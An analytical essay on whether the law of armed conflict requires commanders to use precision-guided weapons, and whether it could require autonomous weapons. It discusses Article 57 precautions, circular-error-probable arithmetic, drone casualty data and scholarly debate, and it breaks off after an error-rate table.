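# Whether the laws of war require precision weapons, and whether they could require autonomous ones

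## What the law asks of an attacker, and what accuracy means

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, is the body of treaties and custom that governs how armed forces fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. It forbids attacks aimed at civilians and limits the harm that attacks on other targets may do to them. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful. Since the 1990s, lawyers have disagreed about how far the limit on harm restricts a commander's choice of weapon.

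Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy headquarters in a town. The headquarters is a lawful target, but families live across the street. The squadron has unguided bombs, which fall wherever their release and the wind carry them, and precision-guided bombs, which correct their course towards an aimpoint the crew has chosen. Either kind could destroy the building. Does the law allow the commander to use an unguided bomb?

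### Three separate tests

The first rule, distinction, allows attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage; the headquarters meets both conditions.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Incidental harm is the death, injury or damage that an attack on a lawful target causes to civilians and their property. In *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, Schmitt (2005) warns that critics often misread "excessive", which compares the harm with the military advantage, as "extensive", which describes only the amount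 of harm. An attack may therefore be lawful despite many expected civilian deaths if the anticipated military gain is large enough, or unlawful because of one if the gain is trivial.

The rule on precautions applies even to an attack that passes both of these tests. In an invented example, planners expect the unguided bomb to kill six residents and the guided one to kill one. The headquarters is running a major offensive, so six deaths would not be excessive and the attack would be proportionate. But if the guided bomb was a feasible choice and would have achieved the same result, using the unguided one was still unlawful, because the rule on precautions compares the six deaths with the one expected from the guided bomb. A guest author on Just Security, a website on national security law, uses a similar case, with a drone as the more accurate option, to make the same point that soldiers must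 take feasible precautions to reduce even proportionate harm.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes the ban on disproportionate attacks as absolute. The ICRC (2020) adds in a written submission that the ban does not depend on what is feasible. An attacker who has taken every possible precaution and still expects excessive harm has to call off the attack.

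### Article 57, clause by clause

The main text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Before 1977, lawyers had to derive the general duty to take precautions from custom and broad readings of older treaties (Quéguiner, 2006, *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*).

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in his own name, argues that this is a separate duty, though people often treat it as a preamble. On his reading, it covers all "military operations", including troop movements and manoeuvres, whereas the more detailed duties that follow apply only to attacks.

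Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner interprets this to mean that armies must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them, and must look for more information before striking if they are in doubt, but need not own the best reconnaissance equipment. Schmitt would not require a commander to use every satellite that could photograph the target. He would consider how long the extra information takes to get, how much doubt it would remove, who else needs the satellite or aircraft, and what risk its operators would run.

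Article 57(2)(a)(ii) governs the choice of weapon. When planners choose the "means and methods of attack", they must do everything feasible to avoid incidental civilian deaths, injuries and property damage, or at least to keep them to a minimum. "Means" are weapons and "methods" are tactics, so the clause covers how a weapon is used as well as which one is chosen. Quéguiner gives two examples of precautions that did not require a better bomb, one of timing and one of direction. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries on days and at hours when the workers were away. In the Gulf war of 1991, commanders advised pilots to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would probably fall into the river instead of onto housing.

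Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats the proportionality rule as an instruction to planners. Article 57(2)(b) extends both distinction and proportionality beyond planning by requiring forces to call off or pause an attack once they can see that its target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty falls on pilots and tank crews as well as their superiors. With guided weapons, a crew can sometimes fulfil it even after firing. Quéguiner cites a NATO briefing from April 1999 about a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a Yugoslav radar when he noticed a church beside it and steered the weapon into some woods.

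Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Article 57(3) requires an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage to pick the one where an attack would endanger civilians least. An attacker who could disable a telephone network equally well by hitting the exchange in town or the lines outside it has to hit the lines.

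### What "feasible" means

The commander's case depends almost entirely on the word "feasible". When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, it read the word as covering what was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner explains that this seemed to let military interests override humanitarian ones. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it changed its wording to what is now the accepted definition. Feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the situation the attacker faces, which covers humanitarian as well as military considerations. Treaties on mines and on incendiary weapons contain the same definition, and the ICRC still uses it.

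The duty depends on the attacker's equipment. A commander who has no guided bombs does not break the law by failing to use one, but a commander who has them must weigh their effect on civilians against military considerations, such as the need to keep some for later. Lawyers disagree about when that weighing creates an outright duty to use them.

### Whom the rules bind

As a treaty, Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, 175 of them by June 2025 according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Their absence matters because both have large stocks of guided weapons and use them often. But Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, report that both countries recognise the Protocol's core targeting rules as generally reflecting customary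 international law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. The American naval handbook on the law of operations restates most of these rules. The ICRC holds that proportionality and precautions also bind non-state armed groups, and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

A government can accept a rule as customary international law without accepting anyone else's interpretation of it. The United States, for example, can agree that it must take all feasible precautions and still dispute what was feasible in a particular case.

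### Accuracy and precision

People use "accuracy" and "precision" interchangeably, which causes problems here. Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Precision, as Schmitt uses the term, is the wider ability to find and identify the right target, hit it accurately and in time, and judge afterwards whether the strike worked. It depends on intelligence, surveillance and communications at least as much as on the bomb.

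Two American strikes in Afghanistan show the difference. During Operation Enduring Freedom, the campaign that began in 2001, US aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses. Markham and Schmitt stress that weapon accuracy played no role in the error, because the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. In an earlier article, Schmitt attributes the error to misidentification of the target, followed by poor communication among the coalition forces. In the terms of Article 57, the failure was in verifying the target, so a more accurate missile would not have prevented it. The warehouses carried Red Cross markings, and some critics thought that pilots flying lower would have seen them.

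Greater precision does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths overall. Schmitt points out that it allows forces to attack targets, especially in cities, that they would once have left alone because the expected harm was excessive. Each strike may do less damage while the number of strikes near civilians goes up.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aimpoint within which half the weapons fall. With a CEP of 100 metres, the other half land more than 100 metres from the aimpoint, some of them much farther.

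With one assumption, CEP gives the odds for any other distance. Suppose the errors left and right and the errors long and short are independent, follow the same bell curve with spread σ, and centre on the aimpoint. The chance of landing within a distance r is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). By definition this chance is one half when r equals the CEP, which makes the CEP about 1.18σ. Substituting for σ gives:

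P(within r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

A Just Security article gives a CEP of at least 305 metres for a fighter-bomber making a diving attack in the autumn of 1944, and about 3 metres for precision weapons in the Gulf war of 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999. Suppose a bomb must strike within 10 metres of the aimpoint to hit a building. With a CEP of 305 metres, (10/305)² is about 0.0011, and each bomb has a chance p of about 0.07%. The probability of at least one hit from n bombs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so reaching 90% takes about 3,100 bombs. With a CEP of 3 metres, (10/3)² is about 11, and a single bomb has a chance of more than 99.9%.

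According to Schmitt, the B-17, an American heavy bomber of the Second World War, had a CEP of roughly 3,300 feet, while the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) has one of about 20 feet. The JDAM is a satellite-guided tail kit that fits onto an ordinary bomb, and it cost about $20,000 in 2005.

| Weapon | CEP | Chance of landing within 10 m | Bombs for a 90% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber | about 1,006 m | 0.007% | about 33,600 |
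| Fighter-bomber, 1944 | 305 m | 0.07% | about 3,100 |
| JDAM | about 6 m | about 85% | 2 |
| Precision weapon, 1991 and 1999 | 3 m | over 99.9% | 1 |

The misses matter most to civilians. Of the 3,100 bombs from the 1944 aircraft, about 1,550 would land more than 305 metres from the building, including about 190 that would land more than 610 metres away. Schmitt thinks lawyers today would surely call a system with the B-17's error indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could reliably aim it at a military objective. He also treats CEP as evidence about intent. A bomb that lands within its CEP is hard to condemn as indiscriminate fire, while one that lands well outside it raises the suspicion that the crew never aimed at the target. This inference calls for some caution, because under the formula a quarter of bombs miss by more than 1.4 times the CEP even when nothing has gone wrong. But only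 about one in 500 should miss by more than three times the CEP.

The model is crude because it ignores blast, which can damage the target after a near miss but also reaches the house next door even when the bomb lands perfectly. Schmitt's historical figure for the B-17 is 9,000 bombs for a high probability of damaging a point target, far below the 33,600 in the table. The two figures agree if "high" means 90% and a bomb landing within about 19 metres does enough damage. The model also treats each bomb as independent, whereas bombs released together share the same aiming error.

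Guidance failure is a bigger omission for modern weapons. The formula implies that a bomb with a CEP of 3 metres will almost never land 100 metres from its aimpoint, but an enemy can send false GPS signals or use smoke to hide a target from a laser, and the bomb may then land somewhere the bell curve does not predict. The formula also measures distance from the aimpoint whether or not that is the right target, so it would have given a high chance of hitting the Red Cross warehouses.

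### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses a definition close to this, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view among states, campaigners and scholars. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and it covers decades-old systems such as landmines and missiles that home in on radar emissions. Lundgren and Wood regard that breadth as a weakness.

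The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. A person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or radio signals that match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship. The user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, when or where.

A person chooses the target of a guided bomb, and the bomb only steers towards it. So the ICRC does not count precision-guided munitions as autonomous weapons, however sophisticated their navigation. A remotely piloted drone is not one either, so long as an operator watching its video picks the target and decides to fire. It would become one if its operators let its software make that choice.

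Some lawyers expect autonomous weapons to become more accurate than the alternatives. CEP alone cannot show whether they are, because such a weapon can select the wrong target as well as miss the one it selects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, in an area where civilians are fleeing in trucks of a similar shape. In that case a small CEP makes matters worse, because the weapon will hit nearly every civilian truck it selects.

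## Whether a state must use the precision weapons it has

A commander who has guided bombs must use them when it is feasible and would spare civilians. Lawyers who agree on this still disagree about whether a general rule requires any state that owns guided weapons to use them whenever it bombs a city.

### The claim that custom already requires them

Stuart Belt made the boldest claim in 2000, the year after NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. He argued in the *Naval Law Review* that customary international law already required guided weapons in urban areas. According to Schmitt, Belt derived this duty from proportionality, which is the wrong rule. In the headquarters example, the unguided bomb passed the proportionality test, and only the rule on precautions forbade it.

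Human Rights Watch took a similar position on precision-guided munitions (PGMs) in a briefing paper of February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq: "Only PGMs should be used in populated areas." The quotation comes from *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage* (Lucas 2003), a US Air Force major's thesis on whether such a custom exists.

A customary rule needs two things, which Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, sets out. States must follow the practice, and they must do so because they believe the law requires it. On the first point, the use of guided weapons certainly rose:

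| Campaign | Guided share |
|---|---|
| Gulf war, 1991 | 8.8% of attacks |
| Bosnia, 1995 | over 90% of US ordnance |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about a third of munitions |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 65% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

The Bosnian figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quotes the Pentagon's chief weapons official at the time. The other figures come from Schmitt, and not all of the figures are measures of the same thing. The Pentagon official put the guided share for 1991 at only 2% of weapons, perhaps because an attack with unguided bombs uses so many of them.

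Belt's rule covers only cities, where practice was more uniform than these totals suggest. Human Rights Watch reports that aircraft from five countries used guided weapons almost exclusively in the opening attacks on Yugoslavia. Lucas cites a similar assessment of American strikes on populated areas in Bosnia, Serbia and Kosovo. But other air forces dropped unguided bombs on cities, and Lucas does not think one or two countries can make law for the rest. He accepts that a custom could form among only the states that own the weapons. Belt's evidence of practice is fairly good if the custom needs to hold only among those states.

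His evidence of legal belief is much weaker, because air forces had an excellent military reason to use precision weapons anyway. Lucas quotes an American general who said that two stealth aircraft with four bombs could achieve more in 1993 than the wartime attacks on Schweinfurt, Germany, where two raids of 300 bombers dropped 3,000 bombs. An air force that felt no legal obligation would still have bought guided bombs. The US Air Force's 2002 legal manual also denies the obligation, stating that the law "does not require the exclusive use of expensive precision-guided weapons".

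The American denial also matters because a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can exempt itself from it. Matthew Waxman, whose study for the RAND Corporation Lucas discusses, pointed out that this is awkward for the United States, which follows the proposed rule more closely than any other state while resisting the idea that it is law. If the objection holds, the custom would not bind the country with the most guided weapons. Lucas thinks campaigners are more likely to get their duty by stretching the word "feasible" until governments accept the new meaning than through custom.

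### A duty that depends on the attack

Markham and Schmitt reject any blanket duty to use guided weapons, whether everywhere or only in cities, because the decision "is always fully contextual". They name Danielle Infeld, who wrote about the Gulf war in 1992, as a supporter of such a duty alongside Belt, but this seems to be a mistake. Lucas quotes Infeld's conclusion that parties to a conflict "are not required to use their most discriminating weaponry", and Schmitt had correctly listed her as an opponent in his earlier article.

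Markham and Schmitt rely heavily on the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, an unofficial restatement of the law by a group of experts led by Yoram Dinstein. Dinstein's own textbook also says that belligerents need not use expensive smart bombs "where cheaper 'dumb bombs' will do". Schmitt helped to draft the manual, so these three sources are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

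Their position still requires precision weapons in some cases. Schmitt holds that once a force has fielded a guided weapon, it must use it if the weapon is available, makes military sense and would reduce the harm to civilians. A commander who has plenty of guided bombs, clear weather and a headquarters to destroy in a town is therefore legally required to use a guided bomb. They disagree with Human Rights Watch about whether a commander who has a reason to use an unguided bomb may do so.

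Infeld reasoned that the most precise weapon does not always do the least harm. Lasers cannot penetrate cloud, which covered the region for about two-thirds of the Kosovo campaign, and smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil fields blocked them in 1991. Iraq tried to jam satellite guidance in 2003, but American forces destroyed all six jammers, one of them with a satellite-guided weapon. A guided bomb that loses its guidance may land much farther from the target than an unguided bomb would. Lucas, who collects these cases, replies that a small risk of malfunction does not justify choosing the less accurate bomb. He also thinks an attacker need not wait for smoke to clear if the target is urgent. If it is not urgent, waiting looks like a feasible precaution.

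Lucas's example of soldiers gathered in a city park surrounded by homes is less convincing. He would allow an attacker to saturate the park with unguided bombs, even though some may hit the homes at either end of the bombing run, because guided bombs suit single targets better than areas. But an attacker with enough guided bombs could give each one a different aimpoint inside the park, so his conclusion depends more on a shortage of guided bombs than on the target being an area.

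In *The New Way of War*, Gross (2016), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asks whether a state might have a duty to use drones. In the Just Security article mentioned earlier, he extends the question to all "more accurate weapons". He suggests that the duty could rest on proportionality and precautions, without a new rule of customary law. But he lists many difficulties in defining the duty in advance, so he would rather let it develop case by case.

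For any single attack, this is very close to Schmitt's view. One difficulty Gross raises in the Just Security article is that most law on weapons forbids things, whereas this duty would require states to act. That seems a weak objection to a duty to use precision weapons a state already has, since Article 57 already requires attackers to take precautions. It is a stronger objection to a duty to buy such weapons.

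### Holding the best weapons back

Even if a state has to use its more accurate weapons, requiring it to use them up before using any others could save fewer lives than letting it keep some for later. Suppose a force has ten guided bombs. Replacing an unguided bomb with a guided one would save one life in a village today or five in a city tomorrow. Using all ten in the village would save ten people, while keeping them for the city would save 50.

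Markham and Schmitt accept this reasoning and treat an approaching urban battle as the standard case for holding guided weapons back. The definition of "feasible" is compatible with this reasoning because it includes humanitarian considerations, which can cover people in the city as well as the village.

The example assumes that the battle will happen and that no more guided bombs will arrive before it. If *q* is the chance that both assumptions hold, a bomb kept for the city saves 5*q* lives on average, while a bomb used today saves one life for certain. Keeping it is therefore better only if *q* is above 20%. If *q* is 10%, holding back all ten bombs saves five fewer lives on average than using them today. A commander who justifies holding bombs back by citing scarcity therefore needs to know the size of the stock, the date of the next delivery and how likely the later battle is.

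Commanders can also ration the more accurate of their guided weapons. Schmitt notes that laser-guided bombs are somewhat more accurate than satellite-guided JDAMs, but that forces have fewer of them. He would keep the laser-guided bombs for attacks where they would significantly reduce the harm.

The case is harder when the commander saves the guided weapon for a military purpose. Lucas imagines two very valuable targets and one guided bomb. Target A is heavily defended and has no civilians nearby, while target B is lightly defended and surrounded by civilians. He would attack B with unguided bombs and use the guided bomb on A, so that the pilot could release it from a safe distance.

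This choice protects a pilot and the mission at the expense of civilians, and whether it is lawful should depend on numbers he does not give. Schmitt argues that the greater the expected civilian harm, the more risk it is reasonable to ask an attacker to bear. On that view, the choice is easier to defend if the unguided attack on B would probably kill two civilians than if it would probably kill 50.

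### Cost, and the freedom not to buy

Nobody in this debate has found a duty in existing law to buy guided weapons. Schmitt accepts that a state may have a moral obligation to buy what it can afford, but he treats the decision as one of national policy, even where an affordable weapon would save many civilians. At the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, India stated that Article 57 does not require a state to do anything beyond its means. Lucas takes this to mean that poorer states may keep using the weapons they have. He adds that the same reasoning can work against richer states, since a state that owns a more precise weapon cannot claim that using it is beyond its means.

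The law is less settled on whether a weapon's price matters once a state has bought it. Schmitt finds no legal basis for counting expense when deciding what is feasible, whereas Dinstein's remark about cheaper bombs suggests that expense does count. The two agree if Dinstein meant that a cheaper bomb "will do" only when it would harm no more civilians than the expensive one. If he meant only that it would destroy the target, they disagree, and Schmitt's view is more convincing because a commander with guided bombs already on the airfield can use them in practice, regardless of what they cost.

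Price still affects the outcome because it determines how many guided bombs a force has. Markham and Schmitt put the cost of a JDAM kit at $22,000 in 2013. With ten more kits, costing $220,000, the force in the example could have used guided bombs in both places and saved ten more lives, at $22,000 each. But the commander can lawfully cite the shortage even if it arose because the government chose not to buy the kits. A lower price makes such shortages easier to avoid but does not oblige the government to buy more kits.

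This gap between buying and using could tempt a government to buy fewer accurate weapons, and Gross asks in the Just Security article whether a duty to use them would lead states to spend their money on other kinds. The history of guided bombs gives little reason to expect this. Air forces wanted them because they destroyed targets with fewer aircraft and fewer pilots at risk, and a legal duty to use them in cities would not have removed those advantages. The temptation is more plausible for a weapon whose only advantage is that it spares civilians, such as a costly low-blast warhead.

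### Stricter rules for richer states

The law of war applies equally to both sides, regardless of whose cause is just or who is better armed. In the same Just Security article, Gross raises the problem of principle that a duty to use accurate weapons would impose different obligations on different states. Suppose two enemies each bomb a headquarters in a town with an unguided bomb, and each kills six residents. Under such a duty, if only one of them had guided bombs to spare, only that one would have broken the law.

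Schmitt accepts that belligerents "bear different legal burdens of care" depending on the precision equipment they possess, and he notes that the ICRC's official commentary makes the same point about reconnaissance. This is probably the right answer to the objection, because both sides must take all feasible precautions and more is feasible for the better-equipped side. The ban on disproportionate attacks also applies in full to the side with the worse equipment.

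The idea of a state's own capability is harder to apply in a coalition. Marchant compares American, British and German practice, and argues that uneven technology is leading to uneven application of the law. She asks whether allies have to share intelligence to comply. The same question arises when one ally has only unguided bombs and another has guided ones available for the same mission. It may be feasible for the coalition to use a guided bomb even though the first ally owns none.

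### When inaccuracy is itself unlawful

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I separately bans indiscriminate attacks, regardless of what the attacker can feasibly do. The ban includes attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The usual example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which would probably have missed even a large military base.

Firing unguided weapons at the wrong place can break this rule. In the Martić judgment of 2007, which Markham and Schmitt cite, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that firing unguided rockets with a wide spread into a densely populated area was an indiscriminate attack. The finding concerned the combination of a wide spread and a crowded target, so it does not imply that the same rockets would be unlawful against troops in an empty valley, or that every unguided weapon is too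 inaccurate for a city. Aircrews, for example, can drop unguided bombs with some accuracy.

Better technology makes this ban stricter in two ways. The first concerns separate military targets in one town, such as two barracks at opposite ends. Markham and Schmitt explain that an attacker able to hit them individually must do so. An attacker whose weapons are not precise enough may bomb the whole area, if the attack also satisfies the rules on proportionality and precautions.

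The other change is in which weapons lawyers think can be aimed at all. Markham and Schmitt think it plausible that lawyers will one day condemn all unguided bombs dropped from aircraft, as they would now condemn those dropped by B-17s.

If unguided bombs came to be classed as indiscriminate weapons, states would largely lose the freedom not to buy guided ones. A state can answer a complaint under Article 57 by saying it has no guided bombs, but this is no defence to using an indiscriminate weapon. It would therefore have to buy guidance or stop bombing from the air. The rule would then be the same for everyone, which meets the objection about equality, but poorer states would bear most of the cost. For now this change in classification is a prediction, and continued use of unguided bombs by many air forces would count against it.

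### Wide-area weapons in Gaza

Israel and the UN have disagreed about how these rules apply to the recent bombing of Gaza. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in an Urban Environment* describes a UN report that criticised Israel's use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects there. The UN objected that nobody could limit those effects, so the weapons struck military targets and civilians without distinction. Israel replied that such weapons are often the only ones that can achieve the military objective, and that the UN lacked the operational expertise and facts to judge.

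If Israel's reply is true of a particular strike, it answers a complaint about the choice of weapon, because Article 57 does not require an attacker to use a smaller bomb that cannot destroy the target. Israel would still have to choose the timing and direction of the attack with care, and call it off if the expected harm was excessive. But the reply does not answer the UN's actual charge, because the ban on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit applies even when the attacker has no other effective weapon.

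A duty to use guided weapons would not have settled this dispute either, since a guidance kit does not reduce a bomb's blast. Greater accuracy lets an air force use a smaller bomb, but it might still use a large one. Of the 6,529 JDAMs that Schmitt counts in the Iraq campaign of 2003, 5,086 (78%) were the 2,000-pound version.

Israel's complaint about missing facts points to a general weakness in deciding these cases one by one. According to an ICRC report Marchant quotes, such assessments are difficult because the facts known to the commander do not become public. Investigators may be able to tell from fragments whether a bomb had a guidance kit, but they are much less likely to find out how many kits were left or what the commander was saving them for. This is the best argument for adopting the simple rule Human Rights Watch proposed in 2003, though it is not evidence that states have already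 done so.

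## The argument that a more accurate autonomous weapon would have to be used

A commander with a guided bomb to spare must use it if it would protect civilians without weakening the attack. Nothing in that rule is specific to bombs. If an autonomous weapon would protect civilians better still, the same reasoning seems to require the commander to use it. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker must choose the feasible means of attack that minimises incidental harm.
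2. In some attacks, an autonomous weapon would cause less incidental harm than any alternative with a similar military result.
3. Using it in those attacks would be feasible, meaning that the commander has one available and knows beforehand that it is reliable enough.
4. Its use would otherwise be lawful.

So the commander must use it in those attacks. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it applies only to forces that already have the weapon, since Article 57 does not require a state to buy one.

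### Who says "required"

The argument grew out of a dispute over *Losing Humanity* (2012), in which Human Rights Watch called on governments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt replied in 2013 that the duty to choose the least harmful weapon was the key to the controversy. In his view, that duty already forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm to civilians, work as well and pose no significant risk to its operator. But he added that the autonomous weapon might do less harm, because it might have better sensors, make better decisions in very dangerous places, or carry non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack. A ban would then leave attackers free to use the more harmful human-controlled weapon.

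This implies a duty to use the less harmful weapon, because the more harmful one is lawful only while the other is unavailable. But Schmitt never states the duty, and he concedes that nobody could yet say whether autonomous weapons would be less harmful. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also opposed a ban partly because such weapons might spare civilians. The United States made a similar case in a 2018 paper for the treaty talks in Geneva. The paper listed possible humanitarian benefits, including those of munitions that deactivate themselves.

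In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues mainly that the law permits autonomous weapons. He finds nothing in Article 57 that requires a human to select the target, provided the weapon can comply with the article.

Other writers argue that using autonomous weapons could be required. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, write that states with autonomous weapons "will be legally required" to choose between those weapons and soldiers based on which is more likely to comply with the law. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, concludes that using an autonomous weapon will sometimes be "not just permitted, but obligatory".

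Margulies argues in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that a different clause, the duty of "constant care", binds states as well as individual attackers, so states must make good-faith efforts to give their forces better technology, including high-resolution video and artificial intelligence. This comes closer to a duty to acquire equipment than anything in the debate over guided bombs. But the artificial intelligence he describes informs the people who plan attacks, for instance by alerting them to civilians near a target, so a duty to provide it would not require states to let software choose the target.

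### The comparison with real soldiers

Human Rights Watch objected that fully autonomous weapons could not "sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians". Schmitt answered that even a weapon without this ability can be lawful where there are no civilians, as in an attack on tanks in a remote desert or one launched from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. That is a good reply to the claim that the weapons are always unlawful, but it doesn't support a duty to use them, because Article 57 gives no reason to prefer an autonomous weapon when there is no incidental harm to civilians to reduce. The duty could arise only near civilians, where recognising the right target is hardest.

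Trabucco and Heller reply, more relevantly, that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who often make mistakes. They cite a finding that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. Soldiers also misidentify their own side. In the 1991 Gulf war, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair judgement. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to mistake objects held by others for guns.

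One case from Afghanistan combined several of these errors. American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where the enemy had attacked before. They mistook the metal sickles for guns and the women for men, because the women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four others, all aged between six and seventeen.

A machine would not have been frightened or tired, but it might still have mistaken a sickle for a rifle. Trabucco and Heller accept that object recognition is difficult in cities and that machine judgement lags behind human judgement. They say that no systematic comparison of the two exists, and call for research to provide one. Their evidence therefore shows that soldiers make many mistakes, but not that machines would make fewer.

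They also cite a security scanner that identifies weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. That accuracy would be less useful on a street. Suppose five people in a crowd of 100 are armed, and the scanner misclassifies 5% of the armed people and 5% of the unarmed. On average it would flag 4.75 people from each group, so half of those it flagged would be unarmed.

Article 57 requires attackers to compare a weapon with every feasible alternative, including a drone whose pilot sits safely in another country, so soldiers on the ground are not always the right comparison. A remote pilot can still be tired or biased, but has no need to shoot first in self-defence.

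### What the field evidence measures

The best-known figures come from American drone strikes in Pakistan, where published estimates of the civilian share of deaths range from 5.7% to 25.7%. Much of the variation depends on who counted the deaths and when. Gross collects figures from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, which counted 2,231 militants and about 185 civilians killed from 2008 to 2013, a civilian share of about 8%. It put civilian deaths in 2008 and 2009 at 98, but an earlier paper from the same organisation had put them at 295. If the number of militants stays the same, the higher figure raises the civilian share for those two years from 14% to 33%.

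Some defenders of drones compare such shares with an average of about 50% for past wars. This is a poor baseline because past wars included massacres, sieges and the shelling of cities, while these strikes targeted selected people whom operators could watch for hours. The relevant comparison is with another weapon used against the same person at the same time.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the US Center for Naval Analyses, came closer to that comparison. Using classified military records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, he found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. One proposed explanation is that the jet crews were better trained to avoid civilian harm. Drones may also have had harder missions, since the aircraft were not assigned to targets at random. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume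 that better cameras and longer observation lead to fewer deaths.

The war in Ukraine is reason for similar caution. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, although most of these drones show their pilots live video of the target. The monitors did not have a count of all drone attacks, so their figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The figures also do not distinguish mistakes from deliberate attacks on civilians, which better recognition software would not prevent.

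These figures concern weapons that people piloted, or mostly piloted, while the evidence from Gaza involves software that helped to select targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The officers also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants.

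People approved Lavender's targets and others carried out the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But of these cases, it is the most relevant to how often software picks the wrong person. None of them shows how often an autonomous weapon picks the wrong person in combat, or how it compares with a human operator facing the same targets. The claim that autonomous weapons would do less harm in attacks near civilians is therefore still a prediction.

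### A drone inside a headquarters

Wood argues that a weapon can make many mistakes and still be the one the law requires. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The target is important enough to make up to 20 civilian deaths proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would also kill all the soldiers, but it would kill only three to five of the civilians. Those deaths would happen because the drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that dropping the bomb would be illegal, unless the attacker had a pressing military need to keep the drone for a later mission.

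His comparison leaves out the obvious option of having a person fly the same drone. A pilot watching the video could probably tell a mop from a rifle, and Article 57 would then favour the piloted version. The duty to use the autonomous version would arise only if a pilot could not do the job, perhaps because the enemy was jamming the radio link or the fighting inside was too fast. Those conditions do occur in war, but the duty would still be much narrower than the choice between a bomb and a drone suggests.

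Another objection is that the drone seems to breach the legal principle of distinction, which forbids attacks directed at civilians. The drone picks out the secretary and shoots her, whereas the bomb kills her because she is near the target. Wood replies that a machine cannot commit an attack in the legal sense, because it carries out a process that a person has started. That person directs the drone at the command centre, as a pilot would direct the bomb, and expects it to kill fewer civilians than the bomb would.

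The reply is convincing for this building, where the bomb would have killed the same secretary anyway, but less so for a weapon that searches a wide area. If an autonomous weapon searching for military trucks destroys a family's truck several kilometres from the nearest soldier, it has killed people whom a bomb on the real target would have left unharmed. Their deaths are hard to call incidental, and the attacker may also have breached the separate duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

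### Error rates and the number of attacks

Even if the law counts harm from mistaken targeting as incidental, a commander has to weigh the harm from an autonomous weapon's mistakes against the harm it avoids. Suppose human-directed attacks hit the wrong target 5% of the time, killing four civilians each time, and otherwise kill 0.5 civilians on average. Expected deaths per attack are 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.675. An autonomous weapon is more accurate, so it halves the deaths when it selects the right target, but it may select the wrong one more often.

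| Attack | Chance of wrong target | Average deaths if target is right | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed | 5% | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Machine, more errors | 15% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
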